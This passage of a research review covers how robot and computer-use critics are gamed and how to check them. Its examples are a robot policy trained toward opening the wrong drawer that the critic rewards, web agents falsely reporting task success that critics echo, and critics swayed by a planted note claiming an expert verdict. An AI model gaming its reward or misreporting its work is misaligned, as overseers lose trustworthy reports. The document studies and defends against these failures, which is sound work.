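This calculation is a simplification because it gives every attempt in a class the class's average score. The exact formula uses each attempt's own score, which gives more weight to the highest-scoring attempts. *CriticHack* used the exact formula and set the strength of the tilt to match the actual rise in Robometer's scores. The formula gave increases of 9.7 points for success and 7.2 for the wrong drawer, while the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. It accounts only for changes in how often the robot does things it already did. Real training also produces new behavior,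 which may be why the formula underestimated the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

The rule comes from research on chatbots. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) asked why training on human preferences can make a language model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They showed that when every answer either agrees with the user or corrects them, a small amount of training increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

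Shapira and colleagues also warn that average scores can mislead when training is strong. Suppose that a tenth of wrong-drawer failures score 1.0 and the rest score 0.1, while every other attempt scores 0.3. Wrong-drawer failures then average only 0.19, so gentle training makes them rarer. But at $1/\beta = 10$, the average multiplier is about 2,200 for wrong-drawer failures and 20 for other attempts, because the few top scores dominate the average multiplier.

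The *CriticHack* researchers left the robot's policy unchanged and trained only a selector, which picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In two runs with strong training on Robometer's scores, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A falling success rate would alert the person training the robot, but with weaker training the success rate rises and hides the same flaw in the critic.

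Across the five drawer runs with a selector, the growth in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap between their average score and the overall average, and 0.10 with the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures. Five runs are too few for precise figures, but the results fit the theory, in which the ranking of those two outcomes doesn't determine whether wrong-drawer failures increase.

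### Predictions for stacked cubes

The rule uses only the initial policy's attempts, so the researchers could test it by making predictions before they trained anything. They chose a different task, in which a simulated robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. Next to the red cube is a decoy, which is either blue or a slightly different red.

On this task, a wrong-object failure means stacking the decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the researchers swapped two similar cubes, the robot kept reaching for the same places about as often as before. If training makes it favour one position, it will stack whichever cube is there, so each additional decoy stack tends to replace a target stack. The relevant question is therefore whether decoy stacks score higher than target stacks, rather than higher than the average attempt.

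That depended on the layout, because Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube it was.

| Target's position and type of decoy | Average score, target stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Prediction for decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% to 69% |
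| Second, near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% to 0% |
| First, near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.67 for near-red, 0.17 for blue | No increase | 18% to 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first layout, training on the true reward eliminated decoy stacks, so Robometer's scores caused the increase. In the other two, training on Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%.

The mixed layout was the most demanding test. Its near-red decoys stood in the same position as in the first layout and scored just as high, so a calculation for them alone predicted more near-red decoy stacks. But those stacks disappeared too, because the policy chooses one position for both colours, and the blue decoys scored so low that the combined scores favoured the target's position.

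The second layout shows how much depends on choosing the right comparison. Decoy stacks scored 0.52 there, while the average over all attempts was 0.34. The drawer task's version of the rule would have predicted an increase, but the opposite happened. Applying the rule requires first finding out what the policy trades one outcome against, and the researchers needed a separate experiment with swapped cubes to do that.

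### A check before training

The researchers turned the rule into a check:

1. Run the initial policy once on the test set.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the critic.
4. Reject the critic if the average score of wrong-object failures is higher than that of the attempts they compete with.

This check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. A program can supply the labels in a simulator, and a person can supply them for a real robot by watching the videos from that one round. The researchers tried the check on the 120 real trials of the initial policy, and Robometer failed there too. It gave trials that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successful trials and 0.10 for all trials.

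The check was right in all nine studies that trained the whole policy, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. It predicts the direction of the change but gives little information about its size. On the drawer task, the wrong drawer scored 0.29 above the average with Robometer's plain score and 0.07 above it with the version that has a per-step penalty, yet wrong-drawer failures rose by about 11 points with both. For each decision, the training algorithm estimates how much better or worse the attempt went than expected, and it standardizes these estimates in every round of training. That probably explains why the smaller gap increased failures as much as the larger one.

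Step 2 also requires knowing which failure to look for. Someone who had never thought of wrong drawers would group those cases with the other failures, and the check would then have nothing to compare.

### Putting the other drawers back

A wrong-drawer failure gets a high score because a drawer visibly opens, so the researchers changed the images. After each attempt, their program takes the simulator's record of the eight moments shown to the critic, returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and redraws the images. The robot and the named object stay where they were. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot pulled out the upper drawer, these images show an arm in front of a cabinet in which nothing has moved.

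On the initial policy's attempts, redrawing the images lowered the wrong drawer's average score from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. The average score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Robometer with redrawn images therefore passes the check, and training confirmed the prediction. Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, almost the same as with the ground-truth reward. In the cube layout where decoy stacks had risen to 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained on the redrawn images opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's ordinary scores. Both groups succeeded about equally often.

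Several simpler repairs failed:

- Redrawing the images without moving anything back. Wrong-drawer failures still rose, from 72 to 133 out of 512, so the reset was what mattered.
- Giving no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The robot nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 initial successes, so this rule punished nearly all of them. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.
- Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". Because Robometer confuses the two instructions, the difference was usually higher for the wrong drawer than for the right one.
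- Training less. In the second layout, wrong-drawer failures were already rising at the first checkpoint and rose further at each later one, so stopping early reduces the harm and the benefit together.

Labels from the simulator did work. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize success from 384 labelled attempts, and used its output as the reward in the second layout. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-drawer failures didn't increase. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score made practically no difference. But the classifier works only for the task it was trained on, so each new task would need its own labels, which a general critic is meant to avoid.

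Redrawing the images needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore an earlier state and move single objects. Someone or something must also identify the object the instruction means, which Robometer failed to do. For "open the middle drawer" the researchers could specify this by hand. With thousands of different instructions, another model might have to do it and could make the same mistake. A reset also hides whatever else the robot did, so a robot that knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer would not be penalized. The method also doesn't suit tasks in which the robot has to move an obstacle that the instruction doesn't mention.

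All of this evidence comes from two simulated tasks and one real cabinet, so it can't show how common the problem is across robot tasks. But anyone can use Robometer to train a robot, because Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offers it in its robotics library, LeRobot. *CriticHack* recommends training future critics on videos in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene. Such videos would teach critics to tell the right object from the wrong one, which pairs of unrelated tasks can fail to do.

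## Judging the state of a computer from screenshots and logs

*CriticHack* could put the wrong drawer back only because its simulator stored the position of every object. Ordinary software also stores its own state. A spreadsheet program, for example, stores the exact contents of each cell, and another program can read them. So when an agent works on a computer by clicking and typing, researchers can often check a critic's account of the computer's state against the actual state.

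### One cell or two

Suppose an agent has to enter "alpha" in cell A1 of a spreadsheet and "beta" in B1, the cell to its right, but it types "alpha beta" into A1. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this mistake to show how a screenshot can hide an error. The two words appear side by side either way, because spreadsheet programs usually let long text run over into an empty neighbouring cell. To catch the mistake, the critic has to notice where a word sits relative to a thin grey gridline.

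An action log lists the agent's clicks and keystrokes. Here it has a space between the words where there should be a Tab, so a careful critic could work out the mistake. But the log doesn't show how the application responded. If a dialog box was open, even correct keystrokes may never have reached the sheet.

A program that queries the spreadsheet reads the cell contents directly instead of inferring them, and gets "alpha beta" for A1 and nothing for B1.

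OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with about seven such checks per task. Each application has its own checking program, which uses whatever access the application offers, such as an office suite's programming interface, a browser's debugging tools, a settings database or the saved file.

Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 completed attempts, then compared their verdicts with those of the coded checkers and a critic. All three used the same checklist. The critic read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at the screenshots from those steps, with the option to ask for more.

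| | Agreement with people on single checks | Agreement with people on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coded checkers | 97.3% | 113 of 120 |
| Critic | 92.2% | 95 of 120 |

The gap grows from 5 points to 15 because a task counts as done only if every check passes, so one misread cell can change the verdict.

Wei and colleagues describe two ways the critic fails. In a dense interface such as a spreadsheet, it may miss a mistake only a few pixels wide or fail to notice that the agent formatted the wrong selection. In a terminal, a window for typed commands, the screenshot shows only one screenful of text, so an error message may have scrolled out of view, and nothing on the screen shows that a file is missing. A critic that read screenshots more accurately would make fewer mistakes about the spreadsheet, but it would still have to guess about the terminal.

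### When the coded checker is wrong

A coded checker assumes that the application stores its data in a particular way, and this assumption can go out of date. In one OpenComputer task, an agent had to import three pictures into the photo program darktable, give all three the same tag, and rate them. The agent did everything correctly, but the checker failed it on four of the ten criteria, all concerning the tag. The checker looked for the list of tags in a file called library.db, while darktable kept it in data.db. The query returned an error, which the checker counted as a missing tag.

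The critic had seen the tag in the screenshots and marked all ten criteria as met. Wei and colleagues use such disagreements between critic and checker to find faulty checkers. They ran a strong agent on 450 simple tasks, and the critic and the checker disagreed on 159. The checker was wrong in 76 of those cases, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76.

The repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1% on the 120 attempts. Before the repairs, the checkers were only about six percentage points ahead of the critic, so much of their final lead came from fixing mistakes that the critic had helped to find. The method can't find a mistake that both judges make, such as when a checker accepts text in the wrong cell and the critic overlooks it too.

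Some facts are also easier to see in a screenshot than to check with code, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. Wei and colleagues found 17 tasks with such criteria and left them out of the benchmark. This omission probably favours the coded checkers in the comparison.

Older benchmarks have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 23 of those verdicts were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other 7 the task was impossible. One impossible task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

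Reading the state directly wasn't enough to prevent this. The checkers of OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, inspect the final state of the machine, yet 10 of their 57 verdicts were wrong, mostly because they didn't allow for other valid solutions. WorkArena's checkers, which look up records in office software, made no detected mistakes in 24 verdicts. (The audit covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the checkers accept bad work.)

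### Critics of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 expert-labeled attempts by web agents on shopping sites, forums, office systems and the open web. It compares the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 critics and of the benchmarks' own coded rules. The "page outline" in the table is a text version of the web page's structure.

| Judge | Accepted attempts that were real successes | Real successes accepted |
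|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with page outline | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with page outline | 64.3% | 89.8% |

None of the critics reached 70% in the middle column, so at least 30% of the attempts they accepted were failures. An agent trained to imitate those attempts would learn from the failures too.

The rules missed nearly half of the successes, often because of wording. One question asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the park's name on its own. The rule's expected answer was correct, unlike in the darktable case, where the checker relied on a wrong fact about the software.

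Evaluation errors distort comparisons between agents. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, experts found that GPT-4o succeeded 35.9% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 21.7%. Rule-based evaluation gave both agents 17.4%. The GPT-4o critic gave them 47.8% and 34.8%, ranking them in the same order as the experts but overestimating both success rates.

Some critics made mistakes because they accepted the agent's account. A user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the critic repeated the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said the filter was on, and the critic agreed although the page showed no filter. In a third case, the critic reported that the agent had bought a box of cereal when it had only added the box to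 the shopping cart.

Giving a critic more information didn't necessarily help. When GPT-4o mini judged from the screenshot, 64.5% of the attempts it accepted had actually succeeded. When it also saw the page outline, the figure fell to 62.1%. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted it.

### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that critics approved the agent's behaviour far too often, even when its reasoning was hidden from them. The paper calls this tendency agreement bias. The critics weren't simply taking the agent's word for it, since they saw the screenshots and the agent's actions, but they gave reasons why flawed behaviour was fine.

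The study tested 14 models as critics, using about 1,300 attempts at tasks from VisualWebArena and OSWorld. Andrade and colleagues used the verdicts of the benchmarks' checking code as ground truth, after correcting clear errors in the VisualWebArena checkers. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the successful attempts but rejected only 40% of the failed ones.

Common ways of improving a model's answers made little difference. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 47% of failures when it reasoned step by step, and 48% when it judged each attempt eight times and the majority decided. Voting only reinforces the answer that a model already favours. If a critic rejects some failed attempt with probability 0.4, the majority of three independent verdicts rejects it with probability

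$$0.4^3 + 3 \cdot 0.4^2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.352 .$$

Models often know what a good attempt would involve but fail to use that knowledge once they see what the agent did. The remedy, self-grounded verification, therefore splits the judgement into two steps:

1. The model gets the task and the first screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should look like.
2. The same model gets the whole attempt together with its own description, and gives a verdict.

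The model first samples a description $k$ from $P(k \mid q, s_0)$, where $q$ is the task and $s_0$ is the first screenshot. It then samples a verdict $v$ from $P(v \mid q, \tau, k)$, where $\tau$ is the agent's attempt. Because the first step doesn't include $\tau$, the model can't adapt its standard to what the agent did. When Andrade and colleagues combined the steps, performance fell because the model could then do this.

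In the next table, each pair of percentages is without and with self-grounded verification.

| Critic | Failures rejected | Successes accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40, 65 | 96, 92 | 60, 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55, 76 | 94, 88 | 68, 80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64, 78 | 90, 87 | 74, 81 |
| GPT-5 | 78, 87 | 86, 85 | 81, 86 |

All 14 models rejected more failures, and 13 of them also accepted fewer successes. Some of the rejected successes are debatable. An agent told to buy the cheapest product of some type may search for that type and buy the first result. A critic that has just written down "sort by price" will reject this. If the first result happens to be the cheapest, the benchmark counts the run as a success and the rejection as a false negative. The critic misjudged the final state, although it was right that the agent had no way of knowing the product was the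 cheapest.

Andrade and colleagues then let critics send an agent back to work when they judged its attempt unsatisfactory. On VisualWebArena, the agent succeeded 45% of the time on its own, 46% with an ordinary critic and 54% with a two-step critic. On OSWorld, the figures were 22%, 24% and 27%.

False negatives did little harm in the web tasks. The two-step critic wrongly rejected the agent's work on 7.4% of tasks, but only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure. After a wrong rejection, the web agent can check its work and submit it again, whereas the Blocksworld planner discarded good plans that were rejected.

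*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer critic that also sets its standard before seeing the attempt. A model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each one. If the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, the critic goes by the screenshots. The paper reports a false-positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two earlier critics. The earlier critics used GPT-4o and o4-mini and the new one uses GPT-5.2, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

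### Letting the critic open the application

A clear standard doesn't help a critic if the screen doesn't show the evidence. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave five older vision-language models only the final screenshot of each attempt, and the models judged 66% to 79% of Windows and Linux tasks correctly. Sumyk and Kosovan note that many computer tasks depend on hidden state that a single screenshot may not show.

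The critic in *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) can have a second model operate the application after the agent has finished. The critic lists the information it needs, and the second model clicks through the live program to find it. If the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, the second model can open the slides and check each one for notes.

Access alone didn't make the critics very accurate. With ordinary prompts, critics ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 were right 68% to 70% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. They often chose their checks poorly. For example, GPT-5.4 requested a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict, although finding one slide without notes would have been enough to decide. After training on which checks to request and when to stop, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 74%.

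Inspecting a program by clicking around in it can change its state, so the second model has instructions not to finish or repair the agent's work. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could use each finished attempt for only one round of training.

A critic can also find the right facts and then disregard them. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), critics with tools to inspect the environment read a note with the false claim that an expert had already judged the attempt. The note led them to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts. One critic confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then marked the attempt as failed because the expert had supposedly found it incomplete.

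### Agents that check their own work

An agent that works in a terminal can check the computer's state with the same commands it uses to do the task. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to complete a formal proof that $n + m = m + n$. The agent wrote a full proof and ran the compiler, which rejected one step. After the agent corrected that step, the proof compiled. The compiler is a sound verifier, like the plan validator in Blocksworld. For most tasks no such program is available, so the agent has to devise its own checks.

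Luo and colleagues studied ten agents on 89 terminal tasks, with three runs each. Three language models read the records and marked when an agent first had a complete solution, along with the outcome of its first checks. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh machine and ran the official test to check whether the solution was correct.

The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time. Applied to 100 such solutions, the average rates come to roughly this:

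| | Check finds an error | Check finds no error | No usable result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution is wrong | 42 | 26 | under 1 | 68 |
| Solution is correct | 3 | 29 | under 1 | 32 |

When a check reported an error, there nearly always was one. But the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they reported no error, the solution was correct only 51.5% of the time. The agents fixed just 49% of the errors they found.

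Stronger agents weren't better at catching their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, perhaps because a strong model's remaining errors are subtler. But when GPT-5.5 found no mistake, its solution was correct 64% of the time, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because its first solutions were correct far more often. GPT-5.5 also repaired 75% of the errors it found, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired 24%.

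An agent can make the same mistake in its solution and in its check, just as LEARN-Opt's models could in a reward and its performance measure. To improve checking, Luo and colleagues had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, demonstrate how to do it. They warned the model not to take the expected result from the solution it was checking.

The smaller model, or student, first works until it has a complete solution. The stronger model then takes over on the same machine, checks the solution, repairs it if necessary and checks again. If the final result passes the official test, the student trains on the stronger model's part of the work, which shows how to check for and fix the kinds of mistakes the student makes. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of each student on solutions the stronger model produced from start to finish. The figures are percentages of terminal tasks solved.

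| Student | Before training | Trained on complete solutions | Trained on checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |

The difference was even larger on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on fixing bugs in real software projects and wasn't part of the training. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 62.0% to 36.1% after training on complete solutions, but only to 59.8% after training on checks and repairs.

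Better checking and repair explain only part of the gain on terminal tasks. Of the 12.7-point average improvement, 5.5 points came from first solutions that were correct before any check, even though the students had trained only on what the stronger model did afterwards.
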